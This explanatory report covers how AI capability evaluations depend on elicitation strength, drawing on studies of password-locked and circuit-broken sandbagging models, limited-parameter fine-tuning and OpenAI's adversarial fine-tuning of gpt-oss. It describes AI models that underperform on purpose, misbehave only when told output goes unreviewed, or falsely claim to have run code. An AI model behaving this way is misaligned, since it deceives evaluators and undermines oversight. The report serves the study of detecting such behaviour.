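# Reporting AI capability when the strength of fine-tuning elicitation is unknown

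## Why does a capability score depend on how hard the evaluator tried?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks, such as finding security holes in software, and counting how many it solves. Developers and governments use the scores to decide whether a model is safe to release and what precautions it needs. A score depends both on the model and on elicitation, the work the evaluator did beforehand to make the model show what it can do. Evaluators seldom know how much of the model's ability elicitation brought out, and ordinary error bars don't include this uncertainty. An evaluator can respond by reporting the best score that any method reached, by assuming the worst about what the methods missed, or by using profile likelihood, a statistical technique that pairs each candidate value of the capability with the elicitation strength that fits the data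 best. People easily confuse these procedures, which lead to different conclusions from the same data.

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text. This training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. Developers fine-tune their models before release so that they follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An evaluator can then fine-tune the model again on the skill being tested.

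Other kinds of elicitation don't change the model's weights. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. According to AISI, researchers have estimated that elicitation improves performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute (the calculation used to train a model).

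The gap between what a model showed and what it could have shown can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount a case from cybersecurity. On a benchmark named CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, meaning a program around the model that hands it tools and feeds back the results. The model now exploited 71% on a single attempt, and 100% when it had several. (Several attempts make for an easier test than one, so the last jump is partly a change in the question.)

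METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, got a more mixed result on 195 tasks of moderate difficulty. In a simple scaffold, the raw GPT-4, before any fine-tuning, scored 5%, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30%. METR then raised this to 38% with better prompts, tools and extra computation, but that gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The sizes of both gaps are uncertain because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface.

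Elicitation strength, written *e*, is the share of a given capability that the evaluator's effort brought out, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. If GPT-4's best possible score on METR's tasks were 38%, the raw model's 5% would correspond to an *e* of about 0.13. But METR expected substantial headroom beyond 38%, so the real *e* was probably lower, by an unknown amount. The evaluator does know the elicitation budget, which is the effort spent, measured in examples, compute, money or staff time.

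Enough fine-tuning can teach a model things it could not do before. The target capability, θ, is the success rate the model would reach under the elicitation that the claim refers to, whether or not the model already had the skill. If the claim is about attackers who can fine-tune, θ includes whatever their fine-tuning would teach the model.

### Why evaluators began to elicit actively

In its elicitation guidelines of March 2024, part of a collection labelled version 0.1 and an early working draft, METR gave three reasons against simply testing a model as the developer ships it. First, if the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or an employee of the laboratory misbehaves, somebody can fine-tune the model to do what the evaluation found it bad at. Second, even if the weights stay secure, the many users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is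 hard to put a limit on what some of them will find. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has tweaked the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

METR's proposed procedure begins with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. The evaluator then sorts the failures that remain on a set of practice tasks. Some are "spurious", such as when the scaffold cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the model submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. The evaluator fixes these or counts the run as a success. Others look "real", such as bad reasoning about a tricky technical concept. The evaluator makes a good-faith attempt to fix these on the practice tasks, but counts any that occur on the final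 test as failures. A third group involves trade-offs, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another.

METR's guidelines require evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, not to prove that nothing better exists. METR acknowledges that another team might try a hundred strategies and hit on one that produces large gains within a week. It also describes its recommendations as informed guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or checked that the types of failure behave as expected. The guidelines explain well why *e* is low when nobody tries, but they give evaluators no way to tell that it has reached 1.

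### Three claims from one score

Suppose an evaluator follows this kind of advice, fine-tunes a model on one set of tasks, and tests it on 200 others. The model solves 40, so it scores 20%. People may want to use that score to support three different claims.

The narrow *demonstration claim* is that the model, set up in this way, solved a fifth of these tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are best at supporting this kind of claim, since a success shows that the model has the ability, which makes the score a floor on its capability. The score also supports predictions about further tasks from the same set, but not about real-world tasks from elsewhere. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that any capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in the academic literature they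 audited go further and state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about specific models. Their invented example is a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, with reasoning and tools switched off, which a newspaper reports as showing that AI fails at diagnosis.

The *budget claim* is that an actor with specified skills and a specified budget could get the model to solve about a fifth of the tasks. Questions about misuse generally call for this type of claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which evaluators should extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to those of the actors in each threat model. Barnett and Thiergart add the condition that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think this is likely when the attackers are amateurs and doubtful when they are states. Part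 of the evaluators' advantage may come from access that attackers lack, such as access to fine-tuning or to a version of the model without safety training, and evaluators lose that part once somebody steals the weights.

The *ceiling claim* is that nobody could get the model past some score by any means. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes it as common knowledge that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and observes that "this model cannot do X" is only as reliable as the effort spent trying to get the model to do X. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) is somewhat more hopeful. It requires evaluators either to come close to the ceiling through elicitation or to know how to extrapolate to it from the performance they saw, and it describes the science of doing so as nascent.

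How to treat *e* depends on the claim. Statisticians call an unknown quantity a nuisance parameter when it affects the data but is not what they want to know. The textbook example is a population's unknown spread when the goal is to estimate its average. For a ceiling claim, *e* is a nuisance parameter because the reader wants to know θ, but the score depends on both θ and *e*. A demonstration claim avoids this problem because its target is the success rate under the evaluator's own setup, so *e* equals 1 by definition.

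For a budget claim, reporting the score at several budgets is better than estimating *e*. This produces an elicitation curve, with budget on the horizontal axis, and readers can look up the score at the budget of the actor they have in mind. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend this for the compute that a model uses while working on a task. They point out that the high end of the curve is informative about well-resourced actors, and the low end about what people with few resources could do. The budget makes a large difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of cybersecurity task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and about 14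 hours with 50 million. Both figures can be correct because they measure capability at different budgets.

The curve removes *e* only if the evaluator spends the budget about as well as the actor would. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill and subject expertise as well as computing power, and a single axis in tokens or dollars doesn't measure skill. If the actor's budget exceeds the largest one the evaluator tried, the evaluator has to extrapolate the curve, which reintroduces an unknown share.

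A large token budget also doesn't guarantee a high *e*. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The models may already have been near the limit of their ability on HealthBench, or extra tokens may have been a poor way to elicit more of it. These explanations imply very different values of *e* for the same budget, and McFadyen and colleagues do not rule out larger gains under a different protocol.

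### Standing in for an attacker, or for the model

The discussion so far has assumed that a person does the eliciting. Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. In *human-bounding* elicitation, a red team (testers who play the attacker) tries to do at least as well as a human adversary who might fine-tune, prompt or scaffold the model. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation addresses the risk from the model itself, since something in deployment might unlock dangerous behaviour that the test never triggered, for instance because the model was sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The evaluator therefore replaces the model with a modified version that is meant to be at least as dangerous as the original would be in use.

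Checking the human-bounding sort is conceptually simple because it means comparing labour and skill. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are each probably more skilled. The comparison gets harder over time because no red team can match everything the research community will later develop. He proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers.

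A model has no headcount or budget that an evaluator can compare with their own, so the evaluator has to argue that training brings out whatever the model would do in deployment. Clymer worries that this could fail for mundane reasons. The model's best strategy may be one that no human would use, in which case training it to imitate human demonstrations would make it perform worse. Demonstrations are also expensive, and an evaluator may not be able to afford enough of them. He calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) also distinguish misuse from harm that a model causes autonomously. They think an evaluator may be able to justify assuming adequate elicitation for misuse. For autonomous harm, evaluators have to get close to the "true limit" of the model's capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear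 how anyone could justify assuming that evaluators have done so.

Human-bounding elicitation therefore corresponds to budget claims, where the budget is the adversary's resources. Generalization-bounding elicitation is closer to a ceiling claim, but only about what the model would do in one deployment. In this second case, *e* is a nuisance parameter, and there is no axis, such as budget, to replace it.

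There is some disagreement about whether elicitation can give an upper bound on capability. Clymer defines it as a procedure that does, while Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can provide one under current methods. Part of the disagreement is about what is being bounded, since a strong red team can bound what a weaker attacker would achieve without bounding what the model can do. The rest depends on how to interpret tests of whether fine-tuning defeats sandbagging, in which researchers build models that underperform by design and see whether fine-tuning restores the ability. Someone who expects a naturally sandbagging model to respond the same way can accept an upper bound with a safety margin, while someone who doesn't will regard the bound as unproven.

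### Forty tasks out of two hundred

Even if we ignore *e*, the 20% in the example is an estimate, because another 200 tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different count. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range they compute from the data. Coverage is how often, over repeated studies, the procedure yields a range that contains the true value. A 95% interval has 95% coverage if the assumptions behind the procedure hold.

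Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation. They drew true success rates at random, generated artificial test results from them, and counted how often each type of interval contained the truth. The familiar formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title). With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. One of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval. It collects every success rate *p* that is compatible with the observed share *p̂* in *n* tasks, in the sense that

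|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 40 of 200 this gives 15.0% to 26.1%. The familiar formula gives nearly the same range, 14.5% to 25.5%, so with 200 tasks the choice of formula matters far less than how *e* is treated.

In a simple model of the example, each of the 200 tasks is solved independently with probability θ·*e*, so the number of solved tasks follows Binomial(200, θ·*e*). An evaluator who assumes *e* = 1 treats the Wilson interval as an interval for θ and reports a target capability between about 15% and 26%, which we call the naive interval.

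The trouble is visible in the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the unknowns. It is proportional to

(θ*e*)⁴⁰ · (1 − θ*e*)¹⁶⁰,

and θ and *e* occur in it only as a product. A model with a target capability of 20% and full elicitation should solve 40 tasks on average. So should a model with a target capability of 40% and half elicitation, or one with 80% and a quarter. Under each of these pairs the probability of exactly 40 successes is the same, about 7%, and the probabilities of all other counts agree as well. More tasks do not help. With 400 solved out of 2,000, the interval for the product would shrink to between 18.3% and 21.8%, and the pairs would still fit equally well.

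The parameter *e* differs from the textbook nuisance parameter because the 40 successes contain no information about *e* on its own. Someone estimating an average can also estimate the spread from the same data, and more observations improve that estimate. Information about *e* has to come from elsewhere, for example from experiments on models in which researchers have hidden an ability of known size.

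The naive interval's coverage of θ can therefore fall from the nominal 95% to nearly zero without any sign in the data. Suppose θ = 40% and *e* = 0.5. The interval still works for the product, 20%, but it would contain 40% only if the study had at least 67 successes when the expected number is 40. That would happen in fewer than one in 100,000 studies. Only the lower end of the interval can still be used for θ. Since *e* cannot exceed 1, θ cannot be smaller than the product, so 15% remains a reasonable lower bound.

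The binomial model also assumes that a single *e* applies to all 200 tasks. Real elicitation affects some tasks more than others. Removing refusals might turn every refused task into a success but do nothing for a task where the model gets the chemistry wrong. If *e* varies from task to task, the average score is still θ times an overall strength, but that strength is now a weighted average of *e* in which the tasks the model could do best count most. The overall strength therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a value of 0.5 that holds for one benchmark may be far too high for another with harder problems.

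## Can the strength of elicitation be measured?

An evaluator can't work out *e* from the 40 solved tasks, so estimating it requires another experiment. Researchers have tried two kinds. In the first, they hide a capability of known size in a model and measure how much of it elicitation recovers. In the second, they measure how little training it takes to raise a model's score, on the theory that a model needs little training to show an ability it already has. The first kind gives an estimate of *e*, but only for the model with the hidden capability. The second works on ordinary models, but it measures something other than *e*.

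### Hiding a capability of known size

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known property, here a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the kind that much later work builds on. They trained a language model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. For programming tasks, the strong model was a fine-tuned version of Deepseek with 7 billion weights, and the weak one was Pythia with 1 billion. The trained model programs well only when the prompt contains the password.

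The researchers then acted as an evaluator who doesn't know the password. They fine-tuned the locked model and compared its new score with its score with the password present. The password score is the known capability, so it serves as θ, and *e* is the score after elicitation divided by θ.

Papers in this field often report a slightly different number, the share of the gap between the locked score and the password score that elicitation closed. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of the tasks without the password, 50% with it, and 40% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, a recovery of 75%, while *e* is 40/50 = 0.8. In general, if *r* is the recovery and *s* the locked score,

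*e* = *r* + (1 − *r*) · *s*/θ.

The two numbers are nearly equal when the locked model scores close to zero. They can differ a lot on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns a quarter of the marks.

In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, fine-tuning often needed very little data. On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a worked answer and is easier to memorise.

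The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what it achieved with the password, and adding more of them didn't help. On a task where the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, even training on the reference explanations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Training on answers from the strong model itself closed the gap, but a real evaluator wouldn't have those. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

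The researchers also tested what happens when the evaluator has no demonstrations but can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one method, the model made 640 attempts, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse on mathematics, where Pythia is so weak that a model imitating it rarely produces a correct solution for reinforcement learning to reward. A model locked into producing random output did not recover at all.

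Fine-tuning therefore has no single strength, even within one family of model organisms. Training on one category of problems usually unlocked other categories too, including some behind a different password, so an evaluator may not need demonstrations for every dangerous skill. But this worked only between subjects that the lock had covered in training. The lock also spread to subjects outside its training, and fine-tuning on those subjects did little to undo it.

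An evaluator with the 40-out-of-200 result could build an organism from a similar model, run exactly the same fine-tuning on it, and measure *e*. If *e* came out at 0.8, the obvious estimate of the target capability would be 20%/0.8 = 25%. The organism experiment also has sampling error, which a likelihood can take into account. The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the two models respond to fine-tuning in the same way.

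### What a harder lock does to the estimate

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation techniques on ordinary password-locked models and on a harder kind that adds circuit-breaking, extra training that reroutes the model's internal processing whenever the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) that Hofstätter and colleagues found prompting could bring out some hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability to write code, the hardest case. Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text), failed.

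Le and colleagues show that a different edit to the activations can do nearly everything fine-tuning does. They record the activations when the model is locked and when it is unlocked, and take the direction from one average to the other. If *h* is the activation at some layer, *v* the direction (scaled to length 1) and *t* the average position of the unlocked model along it, they replace *h* with

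*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t v*.

This edit replaces the model's current position along the direction with the unlocked position. It is applied at five layers and leaves the weights alone. In one small model, the locked state sat at −28 and the unlocked state at +68, and accuracy stayed flat until the edit had covered roughly 60% of the distance, then jumped. The lock has a threshold, which would explain why smaller nudges had seemed to do nothing.

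Across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Values above 100% are within measurement noise, though fine-tuning can also teach a model slightly more than the lock hid. Adding random noise to the model, another technique from the literature, recovered at most 3%. On three models specialised for code, the edit recovered 92% to 105% of a hidden coding ability. On a general-purpose model, it recovered only 39% and damaged the model's unlocked performance.

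These figures overstate how well the method would work in the field, because Le and colleagues used the password to record the unlocked activations and an evaluator wouldn't have it. The recording can come from a different subject than the dangerous one. One made on school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge, but without a password, recovery fell to about 28%. The direction also depends on how the researchers induced the underperformance. A direction they took from a model told to answer badly recovered roughly none of the gap in a model they had trained to answer badly.

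*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that leaves the weights unchanged. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. The method switches off the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when a prompt tells the model to underperform. In four models of 20 to 70 billion weights, this recovered part of the suppressed MMLU score, by an amount that varied between models, and lowered normal accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. This method also starts by comparing the model when it is trying with the model when it is not.

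Elicitation recovered much less when Le and colleagues rebuilt the circuit-broken organism. Their edit made the model slightly worse, recovering −11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within 4 points of the original model's. Heavier fine-tuning might have done better, and Hofstätter and colleagues had more success fine-tuning their version of the organism. Even so, an evaluator who had calibrated on the eleven ordinary locks would have expected *e* to be close to 1.

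The measured strength of elicitation also depends on the test. On the circuit-broken organism released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the edit seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the coherent recovery was 35%. A multiple-choice calibration would have badly overstated *e* for any task that requires the model to write.

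### Does the recovery rate carry over to natural gaps?

Real models have no password lock added by researchers. When one scores below its ability, it is more likely because nobody found the right prompt or because its training left a skill unused. Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons why their recovery rates might not apply to such a model. First, the password lock is a simple rule ("if no password, imitate the weak model"), while a natural gap may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Second, the researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so the locked model at least attempted the task, whereas a real model might never produce an attempt good enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Third, they had trained the strong behaviour specifically for the task, so it may be easier to elicit than a skill the model learned incidentally.

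All three would make *e* too high on the organism, and so make the reported θ too low. In our example, an evaluator who measured *e* as 0.95 on an organism would estimate the target capability at 21%. If the real strength of elicitation was 0.5, the capability is 40%.

Some evidence points the other way. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock is easy to remove because it was added by fine-tuning to a finished model. They used very small models on a toy task, applying a chain of simple functions to a row of digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, but the total was still small. Le and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning to fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The wording varied, so there was no password to detect. Their edit recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three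 model families. But in a variant where the model wrote out its answer freely, the edit failed in three of the four training runs that produced a valid model organism.

Natural latent abilities exist. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues brought skills out of pretrained models without any human labels. On tasks such as checking solutions to mathematics problems, their method did about as well as training on human labels. A model that improves at a task without being given the answers presumably had most of the skill already. Experiments like this can show that *e* was below 1 before the intervention. They can't show what it was afterwards, because nobody knows the full size of a natural ability, which is why researchers use organisms.

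The eleven models with recovery near 100% were all locked in the same way, so as evidence about other kinds of gap they are closer to a single observation, and a confidence interval for *e* that treats them as eleven would be too narrow. Replacing the lock with circuit-breaking reduced recovery from nearly everything to less than a fifth, a far larger difference than any among the eleven. An interval that covers the unknown model would need a sample of the ways in which abilities come to be hidden, and nobody knows how to draw one. The circuit-broken result could also underestimate recovery for a model that merely lacks a good prompt, since Hofstätter and colleagues designed the circuit-broken model to resist elicitation.

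Another problem is that with a password lock, θ is the score the right prompt would reach, which may not be the capability the claim is about. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their organisms provide little evidence about the harm a model could do with added tools or further fine-tuning, which can expand its capabilities. If an organism gives *e* = 1, the evaluator has elicited everything a prompt could, but attackers who can fine-tune the model may still get more from it.

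### How little training is enough?

The second approach doesn't require a hidden ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and colleagues limited how much of a model fine-tuning could change. They trained only randomly chosen weights and measured how much this closed the performance gap between the untouched model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the gap. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions, closed 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap closed, across several model families and kinds of task.

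A hundred parameters can't store much knowledge of a subject like chemistry. If adjusting them produces half of the improvement from fine-tuning, the model must already have had most of the relevant knowledge, and the training mainly got the model to use it. This is good evidence that the gain came from elicitation.

This percentage isn't an estimate of *e*, because 100% represents the fully fine-tuned model, and we don't know how far that model is from θ. Suppose the model in our example solved 4% of the tasks before fine-tuning and 20% after. Training 100 random weights might take it to 12%, which is half of the gap whether the target capability θ is 20% or 40%. The experiment shows how few weights the evaluator could have trained to get most of the gain, but it doesn't measure any gains that the full fine-tuning missed.

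Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn the same idea into a test. They look for behaviours that a model could show but rarely does, such as encouraging a user's faulty reasoning. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour and let only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters change. (These are usually the parameters of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people train in place of the full model.) Another language model grades how strongly the behaviour appears. The normalised score is

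*R* = (grade after training a fraction *p*) / (grade after training all of them).

An *R* near 1 means that the restricted training was about as effective as unrestricted training. *R* means little by itself because some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues compare it with controls. A control model is a model of similar size that they believe lacks the behaviour. A control dataset contains examples of a different behaviour that they don't believe the model is hiding.

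They first tried this on five organisms that misbehave only when the system prompt says that nobody will review the output. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these organisms from their controls, but training 5% of the parameters could. It also worked on two ordinary models. Earlier researchers had searched a very large number of prompts and found some that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the parameters were trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

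The fraction of parameters trained has to be in the right range. The models learned nothing when too few parameters were trained, and the controls caught up when all of them were, because unrestricted fine-tuning can give any of these models any of these behaviours. Most of the five organisms stood out best from the controls at 3% to 10%, but one that hid laziness needed 10% to 50%. Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, needed 15% to 25% in one comparison and only 5% in another with the same training examples. Therefore, no particular fraction can mark the point where eliciting a behaviour ends and teaching it begins.

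Kane and colleagues study how inclined each model is to show behaviours it is known to be capable of. This leaves open whether the method can detect a hidden skill, which capability testing would require. They also haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and an evaluator needs examples of the behaviour before starting.

### Counting the bits

Counting parameters is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because one parameter can change a little or a lot. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the information itself, in bits.

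One way to measure the strength of elicitation starts from a standard link between prediction and compression. If a model gives probability *q* to the correct answer, a well-designed code can transmit that answer in −log₂ *q* bits. An answer given probability 1 takes 0 bits, and one given probability 1/4 takes 2 bits. This number is also the model's loss on the example, which training is designed to reduce.

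Now go through *n* training examples in order. Before each one, record the loss of the model as it is at that moment, then train on the example and move on. The sum of these losses is the *prequential code length*. It is the number of bits one person would need to send all the answers to another who has the questions and the same starting model, and who updates it in the same way after each answer. Some of those bits went on things the model never learned to predict. To remove them, take the final model's average loss on fresh test examples, multiply by *n*, and subtract. The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

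EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − *n* · (final test loss).

Suppose three training runs each use 800 multiple-choice questions with four options, and each starts with a model that is guessing, so its loss is 2 bits per question. In the first run, the model knows the subject but has misunderstood the answer format. One example corrects this, and the loss drops to 0.5 bits, a probability of about 71% on the right answer. In the second, the model doesn't know the subject, and its loss falls linearly from 2 bits to 0.5 over the 800 questions. In the third, the answers are random, so there is nothing to learn.

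| | Eliciting | Teaching | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential code length | 2 + 799 × 0.5 = 401.5 | 800 × 1.25 = 1,000 | 800 × 2 = 1,600 |
| 800 × final test loss | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| EDL in bits | 1.5 | 600 | 0 |

The first two models have the same scores before and after fine-tuning, but their EDL differs by a factor of 400. The random answers add nothing to EDL, however much computing power the training used, because EDL counts only what helps on new questions.

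Donoway and colleagues explain how 1.5 bits can produce competence at a subject by supposing that the model already contains several rules for responding but lacks the information to pick the right one. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example may be enough to settle which kind of answer the user wants. Teaching a new ability takes more examples. If a task depends on 50 separate concepts that turn up at random, a learner needs about 225 examples on average to meet each of them once. EDL per example should then rise for a while as the learner combines the concepts, and later fall, whereas in elicitation most of the information arrives at the very start.

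*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) tests these ideas in practice. It reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example can often produce a large part of a model's maximum performance. The pattern holds for several model families and for tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. In controlled experiments, the researchers also confirmed that the pattern depends on whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

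EDL has some drawbacks as a measure. It depends on the training method, so changing the learning rate changes the result for the same model and data. It can be negative if training runs so long that the model gets worse on new examples. Learning the answer format also looks like a burst of information at the start of training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their worked cases are deliberately simple, and they don't claim precise rates for real neural networks.

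When fine-tuning works, a low EDL is much more informative than a high one. If a model improves greatly after absorbing a few bits, it almost certainly had the ability already. If it improves only after absorbing many, it may have been learning from scratch, or the ability may have been there but hard to reach, as it was in the toy models that had a lock from the start of training. When fine-tuning fails, EDL is close to zero whether the model lacks the ability or a circuit-breaker is blocking it.

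### What would unlimited fine-tuning measure?

More fine-tuning may push *e* towards 1, but past some point it only teaches the model new abilities instead of uncovering those it already had. Suppose the evaluator in our example adds 100,000 worked solutions to the training data, and the score climbs from 20% to 35% and then to 60%. None of these scores is a natural point to stop and conclude that the evaluator has found the model's own ability.

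A score reached through fine-tuning measures a model's capability only if the fine-tuning is limited. With unlimited data and computing power, fine-tuning could overwrite every weight and train the model again from scratch. Two models with the same architecture would then be assigned the same capability, even if one was the best in the world and the other had random weights, because the score would depend only on the architecture and the training data.

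Clymer describes a practical form of this problem in his essay for Redwood Research. If evaluators fine-tune a model on the task they want to test, it may simply learn the task. He suspects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Evaluators can train on tasks that are less similar to the test, but then they could miss a model that underperforms only on the test tasks.

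The distinction hardly matters for a budget claim, since θ then includes whatever the attacker's fine-tuning would teach. EDL still gives a sense of how easily the attacker's costs could fall. If the model needs to absorb only a few bits, a handful of good examples could in principle be enough, and almost anyone could supply those, whereas if it needs to absorb a great deal, somebody must first have the data.

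The distinction matters most when evaluators want to know what the model would do in deployment without further teaching. θ is then the ability the model already has, and the evaluator's fine-tuning can overshoot it. Suppose the model could solve 10% of the tasks in deployment and learned to solve another 10% from the evaluator's examples. Its score of 20% is twice θ, so *e* would have to be 2, which is impossible because *e* is a share and can't exceed 1. The naive interval's lower end, 15%, is also above θ. It is a valid lower bound only if θ is defined by elicitation that allows at least as much teaching as the evaluator did.

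## What does the best score found under strong fine-tuning show?

An evaluator who can't measure *e* can still try to raise it by fine-tuning the model as hard as a determined attacker would and adding whatever tools help. The evaluator then reports the highest score that any of these methods reached, which is called the best-found score. Evaluators often call it a worst case, because it describes the model in the hands of somebody who wants it to be dangerous. That name can mislead, because a worst-case bound in statistics is calculated over every elicitation strength in a stated range, while the best-found score reflects only what somebody tried.

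The practice matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without supervision. The developer can't recall such a model if someone later finds a better way to draw out a dangerous skill. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to draw out dangerous skills as an attacker would before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of other open-weight models had been reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change.

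### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The researchers considered an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful skills, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This adversary can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which an outsider with the same budget might not have. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

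The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

One of the biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the experts. An evaluator who had tested only the released model would have had an *e* of zero and might have attributed it to a lack of knowledge.

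The fine-tuned model did less well on the other biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored lower than o3 on the remaining internal tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Letting several copies of the model vote on the answer did not improve the results.

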